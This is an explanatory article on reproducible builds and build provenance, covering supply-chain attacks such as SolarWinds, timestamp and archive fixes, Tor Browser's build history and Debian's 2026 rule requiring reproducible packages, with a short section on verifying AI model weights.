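# Reproducible builds and build provenance in open-source software, and their limits for AI model weights

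## From source code to the file that people install

Reproducible builds and build provenance are two methods for checking that a program people download comes from the source code its developers published. They matter most for open-source software, because anyone may read its source code and could look for spyware before running the program. But as Levsen (2026) roughly put it in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk to developers of the free operating system Debian, most people install files that someone else compiled, and no one really knows how those files correspond to the public source code, not even the people who compile them.

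Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote servers. Its developers write it in C, a programming language that people can read but a processor cannot run. A compiler translates the C code into machine code, the bytes that the processor executes. This translation and the steps that bring in libraries, join the pieces and package them are together called a build, and the resulting file that users receive is called an artifact. Few people who use OpenSSH have ever built it themselves. Debian builds the developers' source code on its own machines and puts the resulting package on download servers, and the user's computer fetches it from there.

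The bytes a build produces depend on the source code, but also on the compiler version, the libraries, the operating system, the settings, and sometimes the time or the name of the folder the build runs in. Everything outside the source code that can affect the result is called the build environment.

Who controls that environment varies. On npm and PyPI, the registries for JavaScript and Python packages, developers build their own packages, on a laptop or on a build platform (a service that runs builds, such as GitHub Actions), and upload the finished file. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such registries keep no authoritative record of how a file was built.

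### Where someone can tamper

An attacker can interfere with the source code, the build, or the distribution of the finished file. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a page from the documentation of a framework for securing builds, collects real cases of each. In one attack on source code, someone broke into the server that hosted the code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes. In another, a contractor with legitimate access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. Reviewers have a chance to catch this kind of tampering because the changes appear in the source code they read.

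An attacker who targets distribution replaces the finished file without changing the source code or the build. An intruder used leaked credentials to do this to Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools, by placing a malicious file in the online storage from which its users downloaded. In the 2014 talk *Why and How of Reproducible Builds*, Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Perry of the Tor Project noted that even without access to such storage, an internet provider or a wifi router can alter a program in transit if it travels unencrypted and has no signature that the user's computer can check.

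Tampering with the build is harder to notice because the published source stays clean. Schoen and Perry described a demonstration in which an add-on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, gave the compiler a version of a source file with malicious lines added at the top. Text editors and tools that compute hashes still got the original text, and no file on the disk, including the compiler, had changed. The demonstration was a response to developers who feel that they know what is in their program because they compiled it themselves. Even honest, careful developers cannot know this from compiling on an infected machine.

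The change can also be small. Schoen and Perry give the example of a real flaw in OpenSSH 3.0.2. The program keeps a table of open channels and checks that a requested channel number is within the table before looking it up. Numbering starts at zero, so a table with ten entries has entries 0 to 9. The faulty check rejected numbers greater than ten but not ten itself, so a request for entry 10 reached memory just past the end of the table. A user who exploited this could gain root access, meaning full control of the machine.

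The repair adds one character to the C source, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". In machine code, it changes a jump instruction from the byte 7E (01111110) to 7C (01111100), a difference of one bit in a file of about 500 kilobytes, or some four million bits. Anyone able to flip that bit back, on the build machine or on the download server, could reopen the hole while the published source code still showed the repair.

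### What hashes and signatures establish

By comparing hashes, a computer can immediately detect a single changed bit that a person reading the machine code would miss. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 function, it is 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file. NIST, the US standards institute, calls the functions in its Secure Hash Standard secure because nobody can feasibly construct a file to fit a given hash or find two different files with the same hash. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash, so two people can check that they have the same program by reading 64 characters to each other over the telephone.

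Comparing hashes only helps a user who has a trustworthy value to compare with. If the download server displays the expected hash next to the file, an attacker who controls the server can replace both. Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Signing software computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature, key and file belong together, and nobody without the private key can feasibly make a signature that passes. A file altered on the server or at the wifi router therefore fails the check. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* gives the two main uses of signatures as detecting unauthorised changes and authenticating the signer.

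(The guarantee is only as good as the mathematics behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any common signature scheme is among them. They added that NIST's newer post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate threat.)

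Even a flawless signature scheme doesn't show which source code a file was built from, because the publisher signs whatever file the build produces. Attackers exploited this gap at SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells network management software. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got a hidden program onto the company's build server. CrowdStrike, a security firm that assisted the investigation, reported in *SUNSPOT* that the program waited for a build of the Orion product to begin, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original after compilation. Developers who looked at their source afterwards therefore saw nothing wrong.

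CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, confirms that the doctored file was then signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports SolarWinds' estimate that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. Checking the signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds, even though it did not come from the source code that SolarWinds' developers had written.

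### Repeating the build or recording it

One way to close that gap between source and artifact is to repeat the build and compare the results. The Reproducible Builds project, which promotes this method across operating systems and programs, has defined the property it depends on. Its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if, given the same source code, build environment and build instructions, "any party can ...". The people who distribute the software specify which features of the environment matter and which files must match. These files normally include packages and executable programs but not build logs. The OpenSSH flaw shows why almost identical copies are not enough.

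*Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes how users could avoid having to trust a vendor's build machines or download servers. Independent parties, called rebuilders, would build the same version of the source code on their own machines and publish the hashes of the resulting files. Before running a downloaded file, the user's computer would compute its hash and reject the file if the hash differed from the rebuilders'. An attacker who changed a file on Debian's server would then have to make the same change to the rebuilders' copies, and the rebuilders may live in other countries and work for other employers.

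Users still have to trust enough of the rebuilders. Lamb and Zacchiroli consider a short list of parties that the user trusts, and also a looser community in which users accept the hash that more than half of the members report. An attacker would have to take over at least half of such a community to push a malicious file on users. In 2021, they wrote that a practical mechanism for finding that consensus was still a challenge for the future.

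The majority rule arguably understates the method's value, though. A single honest rebuilder who reports a different hash gives people a reason to investigate, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to prevent even one such report. These reports are less useful when builds often differ for harmless reasons, because nobody will look into every mismatch. Schoen and Perry observed that compiling the same program twice on the same computer often gives two different files, and at the time they knew of only two projects that practised reproducible builds, Bitcoin and the privacy-protecting Tor Browser. And if every rebuilder uses the same compiler and it contains a backdoor, they will all produce the same bad file and there will be no mismatch to report.

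Bitcoin's developers had their own reason to make builds reproducible. A malicious change to their program could lead to large, irreversible thefts, and users might not believe a developer who blamed a hacked computer. If other people have independently built the same bytes from the source code, the developer has a defence, and an attacker has less reason to target the developer's machine.

The other strategy is to build once and keep a signed record. The build platform records the source repository, the revision and the build instructions it used, adds the hash of the artifact, and signs the record. A signed statement like this about an artifact is called an attestation, and the information in it about where the artifact came from is called provenance. The user's software first checks the signature and then compares the record with what it expects, because an accurate record of the wrong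 build also passes a signature check. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives the example of a package that should come from a repository called good/my-package. If the record lists evilfork/my-package instead, the software rejects the file even though the signature is valid.

Records take less work than rebuilds because nobody has to run the build a second time, and they are useful even if the build gives different bytes on every run. They would also have exposed several real attacks, including the one at Codecov, where the malicious file would have had no record of the expected build from the expected repository. But the user has to trust the build platform and its administrators to write truthful records. That trust would have been misplaced at SolarWinds, where the swap took place on the build machine after the source had arrived, so a simple record would probably have named the correct,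 clean revision. SLSA addresses this by requiring better isolation and stricter controls from the platform, which makes forgery harder, though the user still has to trust the platform. A second build of Orion on an uninfected machine would have produced a different file, but only SolarWinds could have arranged one because the source code was not public.

In practice, the strategies depend on each other. A rebuilder has to know the source revision, the environment and the build instructions, so Solarin and colleagues distinguish a reproducible build from a verifiable one, where an outsider can recover all of that information starting from the published file. A rebuilder's report can also be an attestation. In Lamb and Zacchiroli's illustration, Alice signs a statement that source X in environment Y gave her a package with hash K, and Bob verifies her signature before comparing K with the hash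 of his own download.

Neither strategy does much against tampering at the source. The two malicious changes to PHP would have built to identical bytes everywhere, and an accurate provenance record would have listed the right repository. Levsen makes the same point about security in general, that insecure software is still insecure if it builds reproducibly. The benefit is that people who review the source code are then reviewing what users run.

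### Model weights as the output of a build

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that a neural network learns in training. Developers who release a model for others to run distribute its weights as a file. Google (2023) proposed treating training as a build, which turns input data into output data, and the training data as a dependency, like a library in an ordinary program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines the result: the training code and data, settings such as the learning rate, the random seeds (starting values for the random number generator), the random numbers actually drawn, the software toolchain, and the hardware, down to the type of graphics processor (GPU). Someone who downloads the weights is in much the same position as the OpenSSH user. Google compared inspecting a model to taking apart an executable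 program to look for malware, and judged that inspection is not enough to detect whether someone has injected bad behaviour.

As at SolarWinds, a valid signature does not show that a file is free of backdoors. People who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits and is often made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this third party can sign a backdoored copy just as validly as a faithful one. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized copies, and none recorded the build environment. Builds are also hard to repeat exactly. *TabOmics* (2026) describes a small model for tables of biological measurements, released with its training recipes and their recorded settings and seeds, but rerunning the recipes does not reproduce the published weights bit for bit.

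## Making a build give the same bytes every time

Ordinary programs also tend to differ from one build to the next, though for simpler reasons than a neural network's weights. Usually a build tool has recorded some detail of the time or machine in the artifact, such as the date or the user's name. Developers first have to decide which parts of the build environment may affect the output. The guidelines in Reproducible Builds' *Adding build variance* usually allow them to declare the compiler and the project's listed libraries constant, so everyone who repeats the build has to use the same ones. The date, language settings, computer name, user name, folder and processor speed should make no difference.

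### Timestamps and SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH

Timestamps cause more reproducibility problems than anything else, according to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*. A C program can ask the compiler to insert the current date and time into the machine code. Documentation generators often write the date into their output, and archive formats store the time each file last changed. The build date is a poor guide to the version of the source, because anyone can build ten-year-old code today, but developers used to treat it as a rough guide. The best fix is to leave the date out. If users need one, the developer can take it from the history of the source code.

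SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is the agreed way to pass such a date to every tool in a build. It is an environment variable, a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts, so a build system can set it once for the compiler, the archiver and the documentation generator to read. The value is the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. For example, 1445385600 is 00:00 on 21 October 2015.

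The specification, which Reproducible Builds (2015) published for all distributions to share, requires the value to depend only on the source code. It should be the time of the last change to the source, including any changes a distributor made for packaging. Debian uses the date of the newest entry in a package's changelog, and developers who use Git can use the date of the last commit. Tools write this value wherever they would have written the current time, so the artifact looks as if the whole build happened at that moment.

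Some older timestamps are worth keeping, such as the date on a licence file that hasn't changed for years. The 2017 revision of the specification therefore describes "timestamp clamping", in which a tool replaces any time later than SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH with that value and leaves earlier times alone. This works because source files normally date from before that value and files the build generates date from after it.

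Setting the computer's clock back before a build does not make the timestamps identical, because the clock keeps running. A tool near the end of a long build would still record a time that depends on how long the earlier steps took. The program libfaketime can return a fixed value for every time request, but then any step that measures elapsed time goes wrong. Developers traced one source of differences between Tor Browser builds to libfaketime's effect on parallel compilation.

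Some build tool developers have objected that it is dishonest for a tool to write SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH in place of the current time. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* replies that users can already set their clocks to any time, and that tool developers shouldn't judge that choice. Most developers seem to have been persuaded, or at least not to mind. The GCC and Clang compilers, for example, both support the variable. The developers of Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, rejected the change, so Debian patches its own copy.

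Debian sometimes has to rebuild a package from unchanged source because a library that went into it had a security flaw. If SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH stayed the same, the new files would have the same names and timestamps as the old ones but different contents, and a backup program that checks only names and timestamps would skip them. Debian therefore adds one second to the variable for each such rebuild.

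A fixed timestamp can still produce different text in different time zones. Unix time 1445385600 is 21 October in UTC but the evening of 20 October in New York. Builders avoid this by setting the time zone to UTC before the build.

### Folders, names, order and random data

Compilers usually record the path of each source file so that a debugger can find it later, so building in /home/anna and in /home/ben gives different files. Reproducible Builds' *Build path* recommends the compiler option -ffile-prefix-map, which replaces the start of each path with fixed text. GCC has had it since version 8 and Clang since version 10. But some packages also save their compiler options in the artifact, and this option contains the original path. The fallback is to require everyone to build in the same folder.

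Some builds copy the names of the machine and the user directly into their output. The Linux kernel includes both by default, and its documentation lists the two variables a builder has to set to override them. Reproducible Builds' *Variations in the build environment* gives the example of gnustep-base, a set of programming libraries whose build inserted the name of the user who ran it.

File order is a less obvious cause of differences between builds. Most file systems don't promise to list a folder's contents in the same order every time. If the build joins compiled pieces in the order of the listing, they can land at different places in the finished program. Sorting the list first fixes this, but only if everyone sorts in the same way. Sort order depends on the locale, the setting for a user's language and region. The French locale puts "apple" before "Zebra" because it ignores the difference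 between capital and small letters, while the plain locale called C reverses them because it sorts by byte value, which puts every capital first. Reproducible Builds' *Locales* advises builders to set a variable called LC_ALL, which overrides all the separate language settings. The locale also affects how programs write dates and accented characters.

A file's permissions, which record who may read or change it, depend on a user setting called the umask. Two builders with different umasks create files with different permissions, which the package stores. A build can avoid this difference by setting a fixed umask or by resetting the permissions just before packing.

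A few programs write memory they never filled to their output. The build of ipadic, a dictionary for processing Japanese text, did this, and the leftover contents varied from run to run. Reading such memory is unsafe even when reproducibility doesn't matter, so looking for differing bytes also uncovers careless programming.

Builds also use random numbers on purpose. GCC puts random identifiers into its output when it optimises a whole program at once. Reproducible Builds' *Randomness* suggests giving the random number generator a fixed starting value, such as the name of the file. A fixed starting value would be dangerous for cryptographic keys. Reproducible Builds' *mitigating non-determinism* warns that libcamera (a camera library) and TigerVNC (a remote desktop program) create secrets while they build. If the random numbers were the same for everyone, anyone who repeated the build could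 obtain the private key and sign malicious content. The project has to remove the key, or whatever the key signed, from the build.

### The same two files, packed twice

Suppose a build writes two text files, Zebra.txt and apple.txt, into a folder called demo and packs the folder with tar, a program that joins files into one archive. Anna runs the build at noon, and Ben runs it on another computer five minutes later. The text in the files is identical, but tar puts a header before each file with its name, size, permissions, owner and time of last change. The owner is "anna" in one archive and "ben" in the other, and the times are five minutes apart. The files may also be in a different order, because Anna's disk may list Zebra.txt first and Ben's may list apple.txt first. Any one of these differences gives the two archives different SHA-256 hashes, and comparing the hashes doesn't show which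 difference caused the mismatch.

Now both of them pack the folder with this command:

    tar --format=gnu --sort=name --mtime='2015-10-21 00:00Z' --owner=0 --group=0 --numeric-owner -cf demo.tar demo

The sort option puts the files in the same order in any locale. The mtime option gives every file the same modification time, which in a real build would come from SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. The next three options record the number 0 as owner and group and leave the names out. Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* notes that tar on some systems defaults to a newer format that also stores each file's last access time, which is why the format option is included. Anna and Ben now get the same bytes, so they get the same hash.

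Anna's and Ben's archives could still differ. If Ben's umask is stricter than Anna's, they need another option to set the same permissions in both archives. If they compress the archives with gzip, it may also add a file name and time unless they turn that off.

It is harder to guess what went wrong with thousands of files than with two, so developers use diffoscope, which members of Debian's reproducible builds project wrote to find out why two builds of a package differ. It unpacks any archives inside both artifacts, including nested ones, and turns machine code, PDFs and other binary formats into text that it can compare line by line. Debian's *diffoscope* manual gives 50 levels of nesting as the default limit. For Anna and Ben's first attempt, the report would show two listings of the archive with the owners and times that differ.

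Reproducible Builds' *Yosys docs reproducibility* includes a diffoscope comparison of two builds of the documentation for Yosys, a chip-design program. The builds contained different creation dates, one in a time zone 12 hours behind UTC and the other in one 14 hours ahead. The developer traced this to a mistake in the build instructions and fixed it, then found another difference, probably from sorting in different locales. diffoscope shows where two files differ, but a person still has to find the tool responsible. Another program, reprotest, can narrow the search by repeating the build with different settings changed each time.

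Developers still maintain diffoscope, and version 340 reached Debian on 27 November 2026. Debian's package tracker then listed diffoscope as no longer reproducible on four kinds of processor.

### How Tor Browser became reproducible

Tor Browser is a version of Firefox that hides its users' locations by routing their traffic through the Tor network. In 2013 Mike Perry spent more than two months of development time, including nights and weekends, making its builds reproducible. He explained why in the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part One*: whoever controls the machine that builds a popular program, or the key that signs it, can infect all of its users with a single, properly signed update. Perry no longer believed that anyone could protect the machine or the key from the kind of attackers Tor faces.

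Perry argued that disconnecting the build machine from the internet was not enough, because malicious programs such as Stuxnet and Flame could reach computers without a network connection. Browser makers were also carrying data to their build machines. To make their Windows browsers faster, they ran a first version on popular websites, recorded which parts of the code it used most, and gave that recording to the compiler. Perry expected large attacks through the build process before long, and feared they could reach tens or even hundreds of millions of machines. The SolarWinds attack later used this method, but it reached thousands of customers.

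Perry's solution was to have several people build the browser independently and to let anyone else do the same. An attacker can't easily single out someone who downloads the source code anonymously over Tor.

Bitcoin's developers wrote Gitian, a tool for making builds reproducible, to protect their own releases. Gitian starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, with a chosen version of the Ubuntu operating system. It copies the source code named in a descriptor file into the virtual machine and runs the build script there. Every builder's virtual machine has the same hostname, folder names, tool versions and clock setting, which removes many of the usual causes of differences between builds without changing the program.

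Tor used three descriptors, one for each stage of the build. The first built the program that connects to the Tor network and the libraries it needs. The second built Firefox. The third combined the results with add-ons and translations into the bundles that people download. Because Gitian supported only Ubuntu, Perry had to build the Windows and macOS versions on Linux too, using compilers that run on one system and make programs for another.

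In June 2013, Perry reported in the Tor Project's *Gitian-based Deterministic Build System for TBB (Need MacOS Help!)* that different computers still gave different results in the controlled environment, even with the same virtual machine. Most of the differences came from file order inside zip archives, but some were in Firefox's main library, and Perry could not yet explain those.

The Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two* describes how Perry removed the remaining differences between builds. He changed Firefox's packing scripts to sort their file lists, and set a fixed locale and time zone at the top of each descriptor. He also patched Firefox to stop it recording the hostname. libfaketime fixed the clock only to the second, but some Firefox libraries stored milliseconds, so he set those fields to zero.

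To satisfy a US government standard called FIPS 140, each Firefox build also created a new signing key, signed the cryptographic libraries with it and discarded the private half, so the signatures changed every time. Perry left them out of the release, arguing that an attacker could interfere with the cryptography in many ways without touching those files.

Three bytes in the Windows version still changed from build to build. Perry could not find out why, so he overwrote them and recalculated the file's checksum. A reply under the post later linked to bug reports with theories and an apparent fix. The next year, Schoen and Perry listed uninitialized memory in the tools that produce Windows programs among the remaining problems, which could plausibly explain the changing bytes. Users could still compare hashes without knowing the cause, as long as everyone overwrote the bytes in the same way.

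Finally, Tor published the hashes of all the bundles in one list, which any number of builders could sign separately so that no one person's key became the new single point of failure. The signatures were awkward to check, because the signing program GPG could not handle several signatures on one file and users first had to rename each signature file by hand. Perry also hoped to put the hashes into the Tor consensus, the document in which the network's directory servers agree on its state.

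### From Gitian to the present system

Gitian was slow, and its builds often failed for no clear reason, though restarting them usually helped. It also controlled the build environment but didn't fix the tools, so anyone who built outside it would see the same differences again. At a workshop in Athens in December 2015, developers from Tor, Debian, FreeBSD and other projects agreed that tools such as libfaketime were temporary workarounds and that the causes of the differences should be fixed in the original programs. The Tor Project's *Tor at the Reproducible Builds Workshop in Athens 2015* adds that a reproducible browser gives stronger guarantees if the compilers and operating system used to build it are also reproducible.

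Bitcoin's developers switched from Gitian to Guix, a package manager that builds software from exactly specified inputs. According to Bitcoin Optech, a newsletter for Bitcoin developers, the first Guix builds of Bitcoin Core came in 2019, followed by Windows builds in 2020 and, in 2021, macOS builds and tools for builders to sign their results.

Tor switched to its own tool, rbm (Reproducible Builds Manager), with Tor Browser 7.5 in January 2018 (Tor Project, *Update release process document for Tor Browser 7.5*, 2018). rbm fetches the source code and works out the order in which to build the browser's parts, which Gitian had needed extra scripts to do. It can run each build in a container, which separates the build from the rest of the system but, unlike a virtual machine, shares the host's kernel.

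Anyone can now download the build instructions and start a build with one command. The Tor Project's *Tor Browser Build* guide covers Windows, macOS and Android, and the same system builds Mullvad Browser, a related browser that does not use the Tor network. After the build, rbm can sign the list of hashes with the builder's GPG key. A script collects the builders' signatures from a Tor server.

The list covers the files before they receive the signatures that Windows and macOS check. No outsider can make those signatures, so a rebuild never matches the signed installer exactly, and a user comparing the two has to account for the signatures. Tor's website has carried instructions for checking that the browser's published update files match the ones that rbm produces.

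Old causes of differing builds keep coming back as the software changes. One of the Tor Project's changelogs lists a fix for macOS disk images that differed depending on the build machine's file system. In 2025 the project's developers had to fix an archive of Rust code that had kept its timestamps.

### What matching hashes leave open

Rebuilders can get matching hashes even when the source code is flawed or malicious, as with OpenSSH 3.0.2 or the altered PHP, or when they all share some other bad input. Schoen and Perry found that several things the Tor Browser build downloaded, including the GCC compiler and some Python packages, had weak signatures or none. Tor's solution was to fetch each file over several network routes, check that the copies agreed, and write the expected hash into the build. This detects tampering on one connection, but not a library or compiler that was already malicious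 on the server.

Browser makers use recordings to speed up their programs, and a project can make such a build repeatable by publishing the recording with the source code. But people can't read a recording as they would read source code, and it influences the machine code, so Schoen and Perry asked for tools that would detect a manipulated one.

Matching builds also protect people only if someone compares them. A reader of Tor's report from Athens objected that few Tor users can build the browser. A reply pointed out that users can rely on hashes from others who have built it, but someone still has to do those builds. In 2013 Perry had proposed having two or three official signers, along with "secret verifiers" who had no public link to Tor and would rebuild each release and report any mismatch anonymously. To test whether these verifiers existed, Perry suggested fire drills in which the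 official signers would secretly agree on a harmless change, such as an extra space in a settings file, and wait to see whether anyone complained.

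## How Debian rebuilds and checks its packages

While Tor's developers have one browser to rebuild, Debian's have about 42,000 source packages to build for eight kinds of processor (Levsen, 2026, *bits from the release team (Debian)*). A source package holds a program's source code plus Debian's own patches and build instructions. Building it produces one or more binary packages, the .deb files that users install. No small group of signers could rebuild all of these by hand, so Debian's developers have automated rebuilding the packages and comparing the results.

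New packages enter Debian through a collection called unstable, or sid. If they pass certain checks, they migrate to testing, which eventually becomes the next stable release. The stable release in 2026 is trixie (Debian 13). Testing is codenamed forky, and Levsen expects it to be released as Debian 14 in 2027.

### From the official build to a second one

Debian's official build machines, called buildds, write a .buildinfo file for each build. The file records the exact versions of the packages in the build environment, the path of the build folder and the hashes of the resulting files, as LWN's *Lots of progress for Debian's reproducible builds* (2015) described when the format was new.

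The exact versions matter because Debian's packages keep changing. Suppose a buildd compiles a program in January and a newer compiler reaches Debian in March. Someone who repeats the build in April with the newer compiler may get different machine code from the same source, and could not tell from the mismatch whether anyone had tampered with the program. They need the January compiler, which Debian's main servers may no longer offer. In a 2015 talk quoted on a Debian mailing list, Levsen and Chris Lamb said that rebuilding the next release would require package versions that were not part of it. Rebuilders get these versions from snapshot.debian.org, an archive of old packages, and Levsen and Lamb worried about the load this would put on it.

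A program called rebuilderd manages the work. A developer known as kpcyrd started it in 2019, and rebuilders for Arch Linux and Fedora also use it. kpcyrd (2025) explains in *rebuilderd 0.23.1 and debian-repro-status 0.3.1* that rebuilderd monitors what Debian distributes, groups binary packages that came from the same build, and hands each group to a tool called debrebuild. According to Levsen, debrebuild then calls three more tools. The first two work out which old packages the .buildinfo file requires and install them in a minimal Debian system. The third runs the build in that system, which the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine.

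Finally, rebuilderd compares the new .deb files with the ones on Debian's servers. If they match bit for bit, it marks the package as good and can publish an attestation. If not, developers can check diffoscope's report of the differences. A rebuilder can start before Debian's archives hold everything the build needs, so rebuilderd has let operators delay the first attempt since version 0.26.0 (Reproducible Builds, 2026, March report).

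The best-known installation of rebuilderd is reproduce.debian.net, which Levsen and others have run since 2024. It covers trixie and everything newer.

### Two kinds of test

Since 2015, tests.reproducible-builds.org has tested Debian packages for reproducibility by building them twice and comparing the two results. It deliberately changes the environment between builds to expose timestamps, folder names and other causes of difference, which developers then fix. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs fixed so far, with another 262 patches waiting.

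These tests can't detect a hacked build machine, because neither of the files they compare is the one that users download. According to the May report from Reproducible Builds (2026), reproducible builds can show whether a build system has been compromised only if someone rebuilds the official files. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team (2026) similarly writes that rebuilding in the recorded environment, which some people call the "easy" test, checks what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the files they run.

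Debian's distributed packages initially did worse than its test builds. While developers were preparing buster, the 2019 release, the older tests could reproduce 92.8% of its source packages. Levsen then looked for distributed .deb files that at least two .buildinfo files described, meaning that two builds had produced the same file. Packt Hub reported that only 54% of buster met this standard.

The figures are much better now. Levsen gave these for reproduce.debian.net on 9 May 2026:

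| Release | Processor | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| forky | any (architecture-independent files) | 98.3% | 419 |
| forky | amd64 (ordinary PCs) | 97.2% | 512 |
| forky | arm64 | 97.7% | 408 |
| forky | armhf (32-bit Arm) | 97.1% | 507 |
| forky | i386 (32-bit PCs) | 97.0% | 523 |
| forky | ppc64el (IBM Power) | 91.1% | 531 |
| forky | riscv64 | 91.6% | 338 |
| unstable | any | 98.0% | 515 |
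| unstable | amd64 | 97.6% | 469 |
| trixie | any | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| trixie | amd64 | 95.6% | 803 |
| trixie security updates | any | 82.9% | 17 |
| trixie security updates | amd64 | 82.7% | 15 |

Architecture-independent files, such as documentation and Python scripts, are the same on every computer, so Debian builds them once. The low percentages for ppc64el and riscv64 are probably due mostly to packages that the rebuilders had not tried to rebuild yet. About as many source packages failed on ppc64el as on amd64, and far fewer failed on riscv64.

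Trixie's reproducibility figure for amd64 has barely changed since May 2025, when trixie was still in testing and van Baal-Ilić reported that it was over 95%. Debian changes little in a stable release apart from fixing serious bugs, so most reproducibility fixes only reach users with the next release.

The older tests give lower percentages for forky. In June 2026 Reproducible Builds counted 95.4% of forky's source packages as reproducible on amd64. Another 3.3% gave different bytes, and 0.9% did not build at all. The percentages are lower partly because these tests are harder to pass. A package that copies the name of its build folder into a program will fail if the folder changes, but it will pass on reproduce.debian.net, where the rebuilder uses the original folder. Faults in the test setup also cause failures. The May report mentions a huge spike in build failures, which Vagrant Cascadian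 ended by adding the missing passwd package to the system that the tests start from.

But for trixie, Reproducible Builds' *Overview of released suites* gives a reproducibility rate of 96.9% on amd64, which is higher than either of trixie's main figures on reproduce.debian.net. It is easier to match a file you have just built yourself than one that a buildd made a year ago, because the .buildinfo file does not record everything that affects a build. The condor package gave inconsistent results until Cascadian worked out that its build was storing the kernel version. On Arch Linux, the official rebuilder marked the search tool grep as reproducible, but another rebuilder, run by someone called cen, could not reproduce it because grep's build downloads translations from the internet, and these change over time. cen suggested that rebuilders retest packages they had already marked as good, at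 longer and longer intervals.

The older tests can also overstate reproducibility. They had been building the GCC compiler and a related package without some of the optimisations used in the official builds, including those that rely on data recorded while the program runs. Cascadian turned these optimisations back on in May to avoid misleading results.

The two percentages measure different things. Anyone who wants to know whether the packages on Debian's servers match what their source code produces can check reproduce.debian.net. The older tests are more useful to a developer who wants a package to build identically anywhere.

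### The rule since May 2026

For years, maintainers faced no consequences if their packages were unreproducible. Since 2017, Debian's policy has been that packages "should" build reproducibly, which is weaker than "must". According to Debian's *Reproducible_Builds_Sprint* notes, a member of the release team suggested at a 2022 meeting that Debian hold back packages whose reproducibility got worse, as it already did with packages that began to fail other automatic tests.

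The release team adopted the idea four years later. In Debian's *bits from the release team*, dated 10 May 2026, Gevers announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The rule that took effect the day before is narrower than that sentence. Debian's migration software now stops two groups of packages from moving into testing:

- new packages that reproduce.debian.net cannot reproduce
- packages already in testing whose new version can no longer be reproduced, although the old one could

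A package that was in testing before the rule and has never been reproducible belongs to neither group, so new versions of it can still migrate. Levsen says the release team does not yet treat such packages as having a release-critical bug, the kind that leads Debian to remove a package automatically. The 512 source packages that failed on amd64 can therefore stay in forky for now.

The release team can make exceptions for new packages and regressions as well. A maintainer who can't fix the problem can file a bug with the team explaining why. The team can also put whole classes of packages on an allowlist, as it has done with the small packages that make up Debian's installer, and it can ignore results from particular processors.

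Some press coverage went further than this. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* said that the software blocks "any package failing a reproducibility check" from entering testing. heise online's *Debian 14* opened by saying that packages may only move to testing if they can be built reproducibly, though it later described the two groups correctly. Both statements fairly describe the release team's eventual goal.

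In the rule, "reproducible" means only reproducible inside a copy of Debian's own build environment, as Gioele Barabucci pointed out in the discussion of the announcement and LWN's *Debian to require reproducible builds* repeated. The rule applies to migration into testing, so it does not hold back security updates for trixie, which reach users by a different route.

The rule may help security more than its modest scope suggests. If a package that has matched for years stops matching, the software now holds it back until someone finds out why. The most likely explanation is a stray timestamp, but an attack on the build machine would look the same from outside.

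Levsen wants duke, the release after forky, to contain no unreproducible packages in Debian's main collection, and calls reaching 100% more a political decision than a technical one. That is believable for most packages, but earlier hopes were too optimistic. In January 2015, LWN wrote that a fully reproducible Debian 9 did not seem out of reach. Debian 9 reached 93.2% in the older tests, and bookworm, three releases later, reached 96.9%. Levsen now expects it to take "a few more years" to make a whole release reproducible on all eight processor architectures.

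### Is it worth the work?

When the announcement reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter objected that no attack on Debian since 2007 would have been prevented by reproducible packages. Debian is already hard to contribute to, the commenter wrote, and the rule makes it harder for little benefit. Attackers usually go after the source code or a developer's password, so Debian would do better to make its developers sign their work with hardware keys. (The year 2007 came from another commenter, who had proposed reproducible builds to Debian's developers back then and been told they were a huge waste of time.)

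The best-known recent attack was a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression program, which a developer found in 2024. The attacker had spent a long time becoming one of xz's maintainers. Debian's xz package was reproducible at the time, but that did not help because the attacker had put the backdoor in the files that xz published as its source.

Several people replied that the lack of attacks might mean that reproducible builds deter them. An attacker who only wanted to reach Debian's users could have swapped the finished xz package, but a rebuild might have exposed the swap. The objector answered that there had been no such attacks before 2007 either. The question is hard to settle because nobody knows what attackers considered and rejected. The xz attacker also had a better reason to target the source code, because a backdoor there reaches every distribution that packages the program.

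The clean record is limited evidence, though, because for most of those years hardly anyone was rebuilding the files that Debian distributed. As late as 2019, only about half of them had a matching second build, so a careful attack on a buildd could have gone unnoticed. Attackers do target build machines, as they did at SolarWinds, and Debian's are attractive because many other systems, including Ubuntu, start from Debian's packages. But rebuilders have now reproduced nearly all of forky and nobody has reported finding a backdoor that way, which is mild evidence that Debian's build machines are clean.

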